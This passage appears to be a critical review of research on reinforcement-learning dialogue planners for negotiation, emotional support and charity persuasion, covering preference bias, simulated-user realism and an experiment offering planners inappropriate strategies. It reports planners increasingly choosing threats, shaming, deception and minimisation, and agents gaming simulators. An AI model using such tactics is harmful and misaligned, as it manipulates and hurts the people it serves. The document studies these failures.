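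B = √[(1/N) · Σ(p_i − 1)²]

where N is the number of strategies. If a model has no favourites, every p_i is 1 and B is 0.

GPT-4 chose affirmation and reassurance 60% of the time, compared with 17.9% for human supporters. Its fitted preference for this strategy was 4.26. It never chose restatement or paraphrasing, for which its preference was 0. Its eight preferences together give B ≈ 1.35. We can roughly estimate these preferences by dividing each strategy's share of the model's choices by its share of the human choices and rescaling the results. For affirmation and reassurance, this also gives 4.26.

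B is largest when a planner always chooses the same strategy. That strategy then has a preference of N and the others have 0, so the variance is [(N − 1)² + (N − 1)]/N = N − 1 and B is √(N − 1). This maximum is 2.65 for the eight support strategies, 3 for the ten persuasion strategies and 3.16 for the eleven bargaining strategies.

Strategy entropy can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It is −Σ q_i log₂ q_i, where q_i is strategy i's share of the planner's choices. With N strategies, its maximum is log₂ N, reached when the planner uses all of them equally, so the maximum for eight strategies is 3 bits. The human supporters in Kang and colleagues' data score about 2.9 bits, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-4.

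### How the four planners compared

Huang and colleagues calculated both measures for PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP in all three tasks, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B. For comparison, they also had the language models choose strategies without a planner. The "standard" baseline asks directly for the most appropriate strategy, and ProCoT asks the model to reason about the choice first. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

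| Method | B: negotiation | B: emotional support | B: persuasion | Entropy: negotiation | Entropy: emotional support | Entropy: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| ProCoT | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 3.84 |
| PPDPP | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| TRIP | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
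| DPDP | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 |

PPDPP produced the most extreme result, in persuasion. Its B was 2.92, just below the maximum of 3, and its entropy was 0.26 bits, which means it chose a single strategy about 96% or 97% of the time. In emotional support, PPDPP's range of strategies was only slightly narrower than the standard baseline's.

The four planners had lower entropy than the standard baseline in all 36 comparisons across the three language models, and higher B in 29 of them. PPDPP and TRIP, which learn by reinforcement, had higher B in every task with every language model, accounting for 18 of the 29. Unlike the other planners' figures, TRIP's come from runs with varied user personalities, but its B was also above the baseline in all nine cases without varied personalities.

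Six of the seven exceptions are in emotional support, where GDP-Zero and DPDP had a lower B than the standard baseline with all three language models. With Qwen-32B, for example, the baseline's 0.73 fell to 0.58 for GDP-Zero and 0.55 for DPDP. Huang and colleagues suggest that search keeps a planner more balanced because it considers a wider range of strategies at each decision. But this doesn't hold in negotiation with LLaMA-3-70B, where GDP-Zero and DPDP had B values of 2.32 and 2.18, compared with 1.74 for TRIP.

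GDP-Zero's results also show that a planner's range of strategies can narrow without any training. Its lower entropy must come from searching for whatever succeeds with the simulated user, or from a bias towards certain strategies in the language model that proposes them.

Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Principles*, tested PPDPP separately, using GPT-4o and conversations with human strategy labels. In emotional support, the entropy of its strategy choices was 0.07, which corresponds to choosing one strategy about 99% of the time, compared with 0.87 for a prompted baseline. In persuasion, it was 1.03, compared with 2.60 for the baseline. These results confirm that PPDPP can become very narrow, but here it was narrowest in emotional support, whereas Huang and colleagues found it narrowest in persuasion. The task alone therefore doesn't determine how narrow a planner becomes.

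This narrow choice also did not bring the best results. In simulated emotional support, PPDPP succeeded in 50.8% of Kim and colleagues' test conversations, while GPT-4o succeeded in 55.8% without any planner. PPDPP more likely settled on one strategy because an early lead grew during training, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation, than because that strategy was the best for every situation. If it had been the best, we would expect PPDPP to succeed more often.

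### Problems with the measures

Calculating B requires knowing the correct strategy. Kang and colleagues could use the human supporter's next move, although several moves may suit the same moment and the supporter's choice isn't necessarily the best. GPT-4 matched the human choice only 22% of the time. A conversation between two machines has no human move to compare with. Huang and colleagues say they compared the selected strategy with the contextually appropriate one, but they do not explain how they decided which strategy was appropriate.

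This makes some of their results hard to interpret. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero had an entropy of 0.61, which implies that one strategy made up at least 85% of its choices. If the correct answers were as varied as the human choices in ESConv, that concentration should produce a B of about 2, but the reported value is 1.20. One possible reason is that GDP-Zero's most frequent strategy was often judged correct. Correct choices don't affect the fitted preferences, so a planner can use the same strategy constantly and still have a low B if that strategy is often judged correct.

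Some of the entropies are also too high for the usual strategy lists. With ten persuasion strategies, entropy can be at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, but ProCoT's was 3.84, 3.83 and 4.08 with the three language models. The last value requires at least 17 strategies, or about 60 if the entropies were calculated with natural logarithms. ProCoT may have produced labels that weren't on the list, or Huang and colleagues may have used a longer list than earlier studies. With 17 strategies, the ceiling for B would be 4, and PPDPP's 2.92 would be less extreme than it appears, but the fall in entropy from 2.08 to 0.26 would be just as large.

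Differences between PPDPP and the baselines could also come from the classifier instead of the reward. The baselines let a large language model choose the strategy, whereas PPDPP in its original form uses a small RoBERTa classifier. To tell which is responsible, we would need PPDPP's scores before and after reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

Kang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the reward is a more likely cause of the narrowing than the classifier. They trained a RoBERTa planner only to imitate human supporters, on data that represented all the strategies evenly, and its B was 0.60. A LLaMA2-7B planner trained the same way reached 0.36. After reinforcement learning, PPDPP's values in emotional support range from 0.80 to 1.95. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but they show that a small trained planner doesn't have to be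 narrow.

### Why narrowness isn't the same as manipulation

None of these comparisons shows a planner becoming manipulative. The inappropriate strategies come from a separate experiment, and neither B nor entropy indicates which strategy a planner favours. For example, a persuader that always cites the charity's record can have the same scores as one that always appeals to guilt.

Kim and colleagues found that in emotional support, PPDPP leaned towards giving suggestions and kept repeating similar advice without adjusting to the conversation. This is poor support, but open advice isn't necessarily manipulative. GPT-4's strong preference for reassuring people also need not involve pressure or deceit. A narrow range of strategies can still do harm even without manipulation, and Kang and colleagues' human raters generally preferred replies from the less biased systems.

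A planner can also become more manipulative while its choices become more varied. In the invented example, entropy is 1.76 bits before training. At β = 0.05 it rises to 2.00, the maximum for four strategies, because threats have grown from 4% to nearly a quarter of all choices. Entropy falls only once threats begin to displace the other strategies, reaching 0.80 at β = 0.02. A developer who monitored only entropy would have mistaken the initial sixfold increase in threats for an improvement.

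For the same reason, restoring variety doesn't correct a faulty reward. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it, so that options don't become more likely just because they are already chosen often. The learner then chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reward. On their grid, this method found all the equally good regions, while standard training had narrowed to one. Applied to the invented planner, it would give each ordinary strategy about 24% of the choices and threats 29%. Success with people would be about 44%, lower than before training, because the simulation would still reward threats more than their success with people justifies.

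## How the simulated user shapes what is learned

If a simulation overrates threats, the cause is how its language models behave. Training uses three: the speaking model, the simulated user and the critic. Huang and colleagues tried different models in these roles and compared the strategies the planners learned. In negotiation and emotional support, the choice of simulated user affected those strategies most.

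### Swapping the three roles

Huang and colleagues tried GPT-4.1, LLaMA-70B and Qwen-32B in every possible combination of roles, which makes 27 settings. With four planners and three tasks, that came to 324 runs. They recorded how often the planner chose each strategy in each run, then compared pairs of runs with a convergence score:

convergence = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

P and Q are the strategy distributions of the two runs. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far each of them lies from their average, M:

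JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no strategy in common. It stays high even when the distributions differ considerably. If a buyer makes counter-offers 80% of the time and gives information 20% of the time with one seller, and does the reverse with another, the score is still 0.72. If the shares are 95% and 5%, it drops to 0.29.

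Huang and colleagues compared runs that differed in only one role. In negotiation, changing the simulated seller gave scores of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing the speaking model or the critic gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the simulated help-seeker gave 0.1 to 0.3. Across the tasks, changing the speaking model typically gave 0.5 to 0.7. Two planners with the same algorithm and human examples can therefore learn almost entirely different strategies if one trains with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and the other with Qwen.

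The simulated user had the most influence on PPDPP and TRIP, which are trained on its replies with reinforcement learning. The speaking model had the most influence on GDP-Zero, where a prompted language model also proposes the strategies.

Huang and colleagues' scores for the critic contradict their explanation. The scores range from 0.4 in persuasion, where a new critic altered the planners' choices a great deal, to 0.8 in emotional support, where it hardly altered them. Yet Huang and colleagues say the choice of critic matters more in emotional support, because critics easily agree on whether someone has promised a donation but differ on whether a person in distress has made progress. Though plausible, this explanation is wrong unless the two figures are the wrong way round. The discrepancy matters most for persuasion, because the paper gives no range for the simulated donor to compare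 with the critic's score. If 0.4 is correct, the critic in that task has nearly as much influence as the seller has in negotiation.

The simulated user plausibly matters more than the critic, at least in negotiation. Any competent critic will label "All right, $420 it is" as a deal at $420, but the simulated seller's replies determine whether there is a deal, at what price and after how many turns. Those replies are also the input for the planner's next choice.

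A low convergence score shows that the simulated user affects which strategies a planner favours, not that it makes the planner narrow. A narrow planner also produces low scores more easily, since two planners that each rely on one strategy score close to 0 whenever their favourites differ. The favourites could differ by chance, because a strategy's small early lead tends to grow during training, and Huang and colleagues don't report how similar two runs of the same setting are. But chance would have lowered the scores for the speaking model and the critic too, and most of those stayed above 0.5, so the simulated user probably does have a large effect of its own.

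Some of that effect is also legitimate, because sellers differ and a good negotiator responds to the differences. Adapting becomes a problem when the planner responds to habits that no human seller has.

### Giving the simulated users personalities

One obvious remedy is to train the planner with many simulated users instead of one. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated users personas. They combined traits from the Big Five, a standard model of personality, with different styles of decision-making, and had a language model write a description of each character. Then they measured preference bias (B) with and without the personas, for four planners, three language models and three tasks. Averaged over the nine settings for each planner, the results were:

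| Planner | Average B without personas | Average B with personas | Largest rise in one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 2.09 | 2.34 | 0.67 |
| TRIP | 1.69 | 2.01 | 0.84 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.44 | 1.78 | 0.97 |
| DPDP | 1.43 | 1.61 | 0.44 |

B rose in all 36 comparisons, by at least 0.03 and by a median of 0.20. Yet in the note under their table, Huang and colleagues report no statistically significant difference (p ≥ 0.05), without naming the test.

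The two statements are hard to reconcile. If personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of 36 rises out of 36 would be about one in 69 billion. The real odds are far less extreme because the comparisons share language models, tasks and planners. Individual rises may also be too small to distinguish from noise. The safest conclusion is that these personas did not reduce the bias, and they probably increased it by an uncertain amount.

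Huang and colleagues' explanation for the increase also has a problem. They suggest that personas make simulated users more predictable, so that a "logical" donor always responds to credibility appeals and an "emotional" one to emotional appeals, and that reinforcement learning exploits these patterns. Their main example is PPDPP, whose B they say rose by 0.97 in emotional support with GPT-4.1. In their table, PPDPP's rise in that setting is 0.05. The 0.97 belongs to GDP-Zero, which doesn't learn between conversations and has the largest average rise. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the idea about predictable users could still be right, because GDP-Zero's search might exploit the same patterns. It's also unclear why matching appeals to donors should make a planner narrower, since the planner would need several kinds of appeal.

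Zhang and colleagues argue for varied simulated users because a single one represents at most one type of person, and often one too concerned with keeping the other side happy. To test this, they had PPDPP talk to 300 simulated users per task, covering 20 combinations of personality and decision-making style. PPDPP closed deals with 78% of sellers with a "behavioural" decision-making style but only 31% of neurotic ones. In persuasion, its success rate ranged from 12% to 53%.

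They also tracked results on these test users over 1,000 training conversations. PPDPP, which trained with one simulated user, improved quickly, but its negotiation results began to decline after about 600 conversations. A planner that trained with 40 simulated users improved more slowly, stabilised after about 500 conversations and then overtook PPDPP. PPDPP's decline after early gains resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. This pattern suggests that more training with one user can make a planner worse with others, even when all of them are simulated.

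Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with Huang and colleagues', because success and B measure different things. TRIP also seems to use its strategies more flexibly than you would expect from its B. Zhang and colleagues represented each conversation's sequence of strategies as a point in space and measured the distances between points. For TRIP, the average distance was 16.1 between conversations with users of the same personality and 20.3 between conversations with users of different personalities. For PPDPP, the averages were 19.4 and 17.3, so its strategies depended much less on the user's personality.

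The two groups may also have simulated different kinds of people. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated users resisting tactics, such as discrediting the source, arguing back and pleading hardship, because language models are not good at being uncooperative by default. Huang and colleagues followed the same method for building personas but mention only personality, decision-making style and the written description. Without the tactics, a persona may change how a simulated seller talks without making it more likely to refuse.

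TRIP is one of the few planners that researchers have tested with people, and Zhang and colleagues report that it did much better with them than PPDPP. This supports the idea that training with varied simulated users makes a planner more effective. But effectiveness again meant reaching the goal, preferably in few turns, and a planner that has learned to overcome more kinds of resistance isn't necessarily more honest.

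### How simulated users differ from people

One large comparison of human and simulated users covers customer service instead of bargaining. It uses τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent deals with airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

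When GPT-4o simulated customers, 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's turns, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, for example by calling the situation ridiculous and asking why it couldn't just waive the fees. GPT-4o was more likely to drop the matter and try something else, which it did in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

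Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. On the researchers' 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

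These people were paid to play a part, and none had lost luggage or money. Real customers may well be angrier, in which case the study understates the gap. Word counts are also a crude way to detect blame. But other papers report similar differences between simulated and real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please", "thank you" and apologies in 39.2% of simulated users' turns, compared with 19.9% of people's. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users are more direct and emotional than simulated ones, and often confrontational when a service has failed. *TRACER* (2026) reports that real customers are terse and reveal information gradually, whereas language models tend to supply too much at once and cooperate too readily.

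An agreeable simulated user can also change how the model it talks to behaves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries each talk to four language models about four subjects, including their emotional wellbeing. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's background and stated values. An automatic grader scored every message for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. The simulated users averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for the people. The models also scored 0.41 points higher when talking to simulated users than when talking to people.

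Kirk and colleagues found that when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model responding to it became slightly less so. In conversations with people, by contrast, sycophancy on either side predicted more of it from the other side in the next turn. Sycophantic answers raised a model's chances of being ranked first about equally with simulated users and with people, but simulated users valued attempts to build a relationship less than people did.

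Simulation put the four models in the right overall order. But when simulated users held the conversations themselves, they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. A planner could therefore have a realistic average success rate in simulation and still learn little about which people will respond badly to a given strategy.

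In Kirk and colleagues' study, people's conversations about their emotional wellbeing varied more than those on any other subject, but the simulated ones were all much alike. An emotional support planner that practises on such simulated help-seekers will encounter too few kinds of distress, no matter how many conversations it has. However, the simulation used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that there are more advanced ways of simulating people.

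The tendency to agree probably comes from how developers train language models. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared group chats generated by eight models with written chats between people. The models' messages were more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. In tests with one model, messages became even more positive as groups grew beyond five members.

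Bian and colleagues then looked at two datasets of the kind used to train models on human preferences. The preferred answers were more positive on average than the rejected ones, which suggests that training models to please people makes them poor at simulating difficult users. This evidence is correlational, though, and nobody in these chats had anything at stake. The two reasoning models were less persistently positive than the others, so the tendency varies between models.

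### What changes when the training partner is more realistic

Unrealistic conversations matter here only if they affect what a system learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by training copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning and changing only the simulated user. One version of the user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that people had written to ChatGPT. The reward was the average score that two other language models gave each conversation.

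Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants both with simulated users and in a study of 283 people. Participants worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on human messages | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
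| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user based on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that user, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Testing it only with the role-playing user would have made the training look like a great success. The assistant that trained with the more realistic user did better with people and did just as well with the role-playing user, which it had never encountered in training.

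Giving the simulated user a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers, helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% with personas and 68.4% with the user based on human messages. Replacing the role-playing model with a larger one brought no clear improvement. Zhou and colleagues also found it difficult to make the simulated user behave more like a person. They wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its score on the index of resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

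Suh and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that gains from training with an unrealistic simulated user can disappear in conversations with people. It did not test manipulation. The judges rewarded helpful answers, so the assistant that trained with the role-playing user was at worst no better than before. A dialogue planner is rewarded for obtaining something from the other person, so if it adapts to unrealistic reactions, it may harm that person.

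### Why pressure looks effective

For training to favour pressure, the simulation has to overstate the success of pressure by more than it overstates the success of other strategies. Agreeableness alone would not make threats more attractive. If a simulated seller were 20 percentage points more likely to accept any offer, polite or not, every strategy's expected reward would rise by the same amount, and a constant added to every reward cancels out in the formula for the best penalised policy.

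*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies an error of this kind by comparing simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. The main problem is that the simulators fail to show willingness to buy declining in the particular customers for whom it really does decline, rather than that they are too nice in general. Pressure can make some people give in, but it also makes others angry, suspicious or determined to leave. A simulation that reproduces the concessions but not the departures will therefore overstate how well pressure works.

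The invented planner from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. In that example, threats succeeded with 30% of people and 60% of simulated sellers, while other strategies succeeded half the time. One omission in the simulator is enough to produce these rates. Suppose half of human sellers walk away when threatened, and 60% of those who stay accept the offer. Threats then succeed with 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of people. If simulated sellers react the same way but never leave, threats succeed with 60% of them. Compared with other strategies, the omission turns a disadvantage of 20 percentage points for threats into an advantage of 10.

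Even an imperfect simulation could remove the advantage of threats. If one in six threatened sellers left, threats would succeed 5/6 × 0.6 = 50% of the time, the same as the other strategies. If more left, training would start to make threats less frequent.

Threats also look more effective within a conversation when the simulated seller doesn't get angry or suspicious. A real person who has just been threatened may bargain harder or stop believing the buyer, which makes the planner's later moves less successful. If the simulated seller carries on as before, the planner can threaten early without making its next counter-offer less likely to succeed. If the seller gives way a turn sooner, the planner also avoids the 0.1 penalty for a turn that ends without a deal.

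In emotional support, the critic can add to the error. If the supporter says the problem isn't so serious, a simulated help-seeker may thank them and say that this helps. The critic scores only the transcript, so it may record an improvement. Real people sometimes give the same polite reply while feeling worse, but they can also object or go quiet, which a simulated user that tends to agree will do less often.

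Zhou and colleagues' comparison of ratings suggests that the critic is unlikely to make up for this. GPT-5.1 gave the customer-service conversations higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. Language models may therefore judge how a conversation felt more leniently than whether it achieved its purpose. That would make them less reliable critics of emotional support than of negotiation, where they only have to identify whether there was a deal and at what price.

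*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to win the simulator's approval instead of succeeding at the task. Huang and colleagues blame the outcome of their sofa negotiation on GPT's compliant training, which they say left the seller unable to reject the buyer's inappropriate demands. This explanation fits the evidence on realism, but none of the studies that compared simulated users with people exposed both groups to threats, guilt or shaming. Most of the people in those studies were also customers or users who wanted help from the system, whereas a seller or donor has something that the planner wants. The agreeableness of simulated users in other settings therefore doesn't establish how simulated negotiators respond to open hostility.

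An extremely agreeable simulated user could even remove the planner's incentive to apply pressure. If a seller accepts the buyer's first polite offer at the buyer's target price, a threat would gain the buyer nothing more. In practice, the simulated sellers have instructions to defend a price, so they resist enough for the buyer's choice of strategy to matter. Emotional support comes closer to the extreme, since Rakib and colleagues' planner succeeded in nearly every simulated conversation. Almost any strategy then earns the reward for success, so a penalty for extra turns favours whichever gets the help-seeker to report relief soonest.

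## The experiment that offered planners inappropriate strategies

Training with a simulated user that gives in to pressure can teach a planner to apply pressure only if the planner has strategies for doing so. The standard strategy lists offer few besides appeals to guilt. In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues therefore added strategies they considered ethically or professionally wrong. They trained two planners on the longer lists and recorded how often each chose the new strategies.

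### The added strategies

Huang and colleagues name the strategies but don't define them. The working definitions below follow ordinary usage and, for negotiation, the sofa dialogue in their paper.

| Task | Strategy | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation | Threat-making | Warning of a loss if the seller doesn't give way |
| | Aggressive demands | Stating terms as an ultimatum, without a reason |
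| | Subjective criticism | Running down the item as a matter of taste |
| Emotional support | Minimisation | Treating the problem as smaller than it is to the person |
| | Interruption | Cutting the person off or changing the subject |
| | Confrontation | Bluntly challenging the person's account or behaviour |
| | Directing | Telling the person what to do instead of helping them decide |
| Charity persuasion | Over-solicitation | Asking too often or for too much, or asking again after a refusal |
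| | Coercion | Making a refusal seem costly |
| | Shaming | Suggesting that only a bad person would refuse |
| | Deception | Making false claims to get the donation |

For negotiation, they say that they added four strategies but name only three.

Huang and colleagues describe the choice as rigorously grounded in theory. They cite Clara Hill's textbook *Helping Skills* for emotional support and Robert Cialdini's *Influence* for negotiation. For persuasion, they cite a chapter by Daniel O'Keefe, a handbook of persuasion research, and René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking's review of why people give to charity. But they cite each work as a whole, without linking any strategy to a passage, so a reader can't tell whether Hill, for example, is supposed to reject confrontation altogether or only when it comes too early.

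*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, defines such moves more fully. It describes emotional blackmail as hinting at catastrophic consequences, or exploiting a relationship, to frighten the other party into a compromise. This definition would cover parts of what Huang and colleagues call threat-making, coercion and shaming.

Some of the added strategies are close to ordinary ones, so clear definitions matter. If a planner switches from "providing suggestions" to "directing", its measured use of inappropriate strategies goes up, even though the help-seeker may read much the same advice in a firmer tone. The two sides take turns writing complete messages, so neither can literally interrupt the other, and it's unclear what the speaking model did when it received the "interruption" instruction.

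### Ten epochs of training

GPT-4.1 ran the simulated conversations. Training lasted ten epochs, where an epoch is normally one pass through the training scenarios. Throughout training, Huang and colleagues tracked the success rate and the adoption rate, which is how often the planner selected an inappropriate strategy. They don't name the two planners in the text, but GDP-Zero has nothing to train, so they must be two of PPDPP, TRIP and DPDP.

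Language models may refuse to threaten or shame people, so Huang and colleagues prompted them to do so. In a preliminary check on 100 random samples per dataset, the models complied in 85.68% of cases in negotiation, 81.27% in emotional support and 84.48% in persuasion. A hundred pass-or-fail judgments would have given whole-number percentages, so they must have counted several utterances per sample or averaged several ratings. They don't explain which, or who did the judging.

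They argue that compliance was high enough for the results to reflect what the planners learned. That seems fair for the overall trend, but the adoption rate counts the strategies the planner chose, and the speaking model failed to carry out between one in seven and one in five instructions. If a planner chose threats in 30% of its turns, about 26% of turns would contain one at the lower failure rate. These failures can also distort training. If the speaking model turns a threat into a polite request and the seller accepts, the planner is still rewarded for choosing a threat. Coding the finished conversations turn by turn, as *CogManip* does, would have shown which strategies appeared in the messages the simulated users read.

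Both planners chose inappropriate strategies more and more often as training went on, and success rates frequently rose as well. Huang and colleagues associate higher success with threat-making in negotiation, directing and minimisation in emotional support, and shaming and over-solicitation in persuasion.

The two planners' rates appear only in a chart, and the text does not break down the increase by strategy. The introduction names deception and coercion as tactics that became more common in persuasion, while the results section attributes the successes to shaming and over-solicitation. In emotional support, an increase mostly in directing would be much less alarming than one mostly in minimisation.

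To judge how large an increase is, we also need to know how often a planner with no preferences would choose the added strategies. If the ordinary lists had their usual lengths, the shares would be:

| Task | Ordinary strategies | Added strategies | Share of added strategies under random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price negotiation | 11 | 3 or 4 | 21% or 27% |
| Emotional support | 8 | 4 | 33% |
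| Charity persuasion | 10 | 4 | 29% |

The planners may have started far below these shares. PPDPP and DPDP begin by imitating human dialogues, and the standard labels for these don't include threat-making or shaming. If Huang and colleagues kept the imitation stage, it would have taught the planner to give the added strategies almost no probability. The consistent upward trend described could then be a rise from 1% to 20% or from 1% to 60%. A rise to 20% could mean only that the planner was relying less on what it had imitated and trying more of the list. A rise to 60% would mean that it strongly preferred the inappropriate strategies.

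### Did the reward cause the increase?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the reward favours inappropriate strategies over more ethical ones. The way these planners learn makes this likely, but a success rate that rises with the adoption of inappropriate strategies doesn't establish it. A planner that also learns to time its counter-offers better would succeed more often even if its threats contributed nothing.

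The obvious comparison is with the same planner trained on the ordinary list. If it reached the same success rate, a developer could leave out the inappropriate strategies without hurting performance. Huang and colleagues write that planners using directing and minimisation tended to succeed more often than planners using only appropriate approaches. This implies that they made such a comparison, but they don't describe the runs or give any figures.

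Comparing conversations with and without threats would not settle the matter either. A planner might save its threats for stubborn sellers, which would make threats look less effective than they are, or use them when a seller is about to give in anyway, which would make threats look more effective. Ma and colleagues' method of branching from a saved point in a conversation offers a better test. Continuing the negotiation from each of many such points, once with a threat and once with an ordinary counter-offer, would measure what the threat adds.

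A second control would be a planner trained with rewards unrelated to its choices. Its adoption rate would show how much of the increase comes from noise. Two planners and three tasks give six adoption curves, and if each were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. But a rate that starts near zero has almost no room to fall, so six increases by chance are more likely than that. Repeating each run several times would also help distinguish a real increase from noise.

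It would also help to add the same number of neutral strategies, such as asking about collection times or thanking the seller. If planners adopted these just as quickly, the explanation would be that the options were new. If they adopted only the threats, there would be much stronger evidence that the reward was responsible.

Adding neutral strategies would still not show whether the planners had simply found firmness useful. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language-model agents that negotiate while competing in a game of conquest, researchers made one agent bargain more aggressively without training it. It accepted fewer offers outright (51.5% instead of 68.5%), closed about as many deals as before and won 30.9% of games instead of 22.2%. Pressing for better terms can therefore help an agent against language models, even without threats. To test whether planners prefer threats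 in particular, researchers would need to offer them an honest but equally firm alternative, such as truthfully stating the most the buyer can pay.

The success rate also doesn't reflect the price. Huang and colleagues don't give the sale-to-list ratio for this experiment in the text, so it's unclear whether threats got the buyer a better price or only more agreements.

Huang and colleagues write that preference bias "drives planners toward unethical behaviors", but they did not vary the bias in this experiment, and they report neither B nor entropy for these runs. The same reward could lead a planner both to favor a few strategies and to use threats, without one causing the other.

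### Only one simulated user

Huang and colleagues report the experiment on inappropriate strategies only with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, although they had already run all four planners with LLaMA and Qwen in that role. This is a more serious limitation than it would be in most studies, because the simulated user has so much influence on what a planner learns.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones. Strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to the ordinary threats in the dataset. A planner that practises on the first kind of model should learn that threats are useless, while one that practises on the second kind could learn that they always work. GPT-4.1 may be closer to the second kind, but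 we can't tell from this experiment how typical it is.

An easier check would be to test a planner trained with GPT-4.1 on a different simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) did something similar with customer-service agents. An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user kept earning high rewards, but its performance declined when GPT-4.1 played the user instead. Another agent, trained with a more random version of the simulated user, earned less during training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1. If Huang and colleagues' planners also lost their advantage with a different seller, they would have learned a quirk of GPT-4.1.

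Passing that test still wouldn't show that threats work on people. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a method for training simulated users, tests agents on nine simulated users and warns that models from different families may share the same biases. LLaMA and Qwen sellers could all yield more readily than people would.

Huang and colleagues could also have trained the planners with a simulated user that resists. Zhang and colleagues had already built such users by instructing models to resist persuasion. But *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) suggests that a model's training as a helpful assistant may override the role it has been told to play, so researchers would have to check that the simulated seller walks away from some threats.

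Resistance might not remove the incentive permanently, either. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer to get a low price. The buyer soon began making aggressive opening offers, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The buyer then raised its offers slightly. Between iterations 30 and 60, its opening offers became aggressive again, but about 90% of negotiations now ended in a deal, and the conversations were longer. The researchers believe the buyer had become better at persuasion.

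That buyer's behaviour also shows why it's risky to extrapolate from ten epochs. Huang and colleagues warn that planners may become increasingly manipulative as they gain experience. The buyer bargained more and more aggressively over its first few training iterations but then retreated, which a shorter run would have missed. With further training, planners' use of threats could level off, reverse or continue to rise, depending on how the simulated user reacts.

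### Choosing from a list

Researchers, not the planners, wrote the labels for the inappropriate strategies and used prompts to get the speaking model to carry them out. The experiment therefore tests whether optimisation will select a harmful option that is already available. It doesn't show that a planner limited to the standard list would discover threats.

The result is relevant even though a responsible developer wouldn't put shaming on the list, because the same selection process applies to questionable options on the standard lists, such as eliciting guilt. A developer might also add an option such as "create urgency" without thinking of it as manipulation. Systems that learn their own wording can develop such moves without anyone listing them. During optimisation, the sellers in *EvoEmo* (2025) began to invent deadlines and make false claims about their goods.

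*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) gives a rough baseline for how often persuaders behave badly when nobody offers them inappropriate strategies. ChatGPT-4o labelled sentences from persuasion dialogues and found no unethical strategies among 5,078 sentences in a donation scenario, and 40 among 3,610 (1.1%) in another scenario called MakeMePay. These figures depend heavily on what counts as unethical, because the donation total includes 363 emotion-based sentences that the researchers did not count. They also don't show what training on donations would do. Still, they suggest that openly unethical moves can be rare in conversations about donating, and that adding them to the planner's list of strategies may account for much of their use in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

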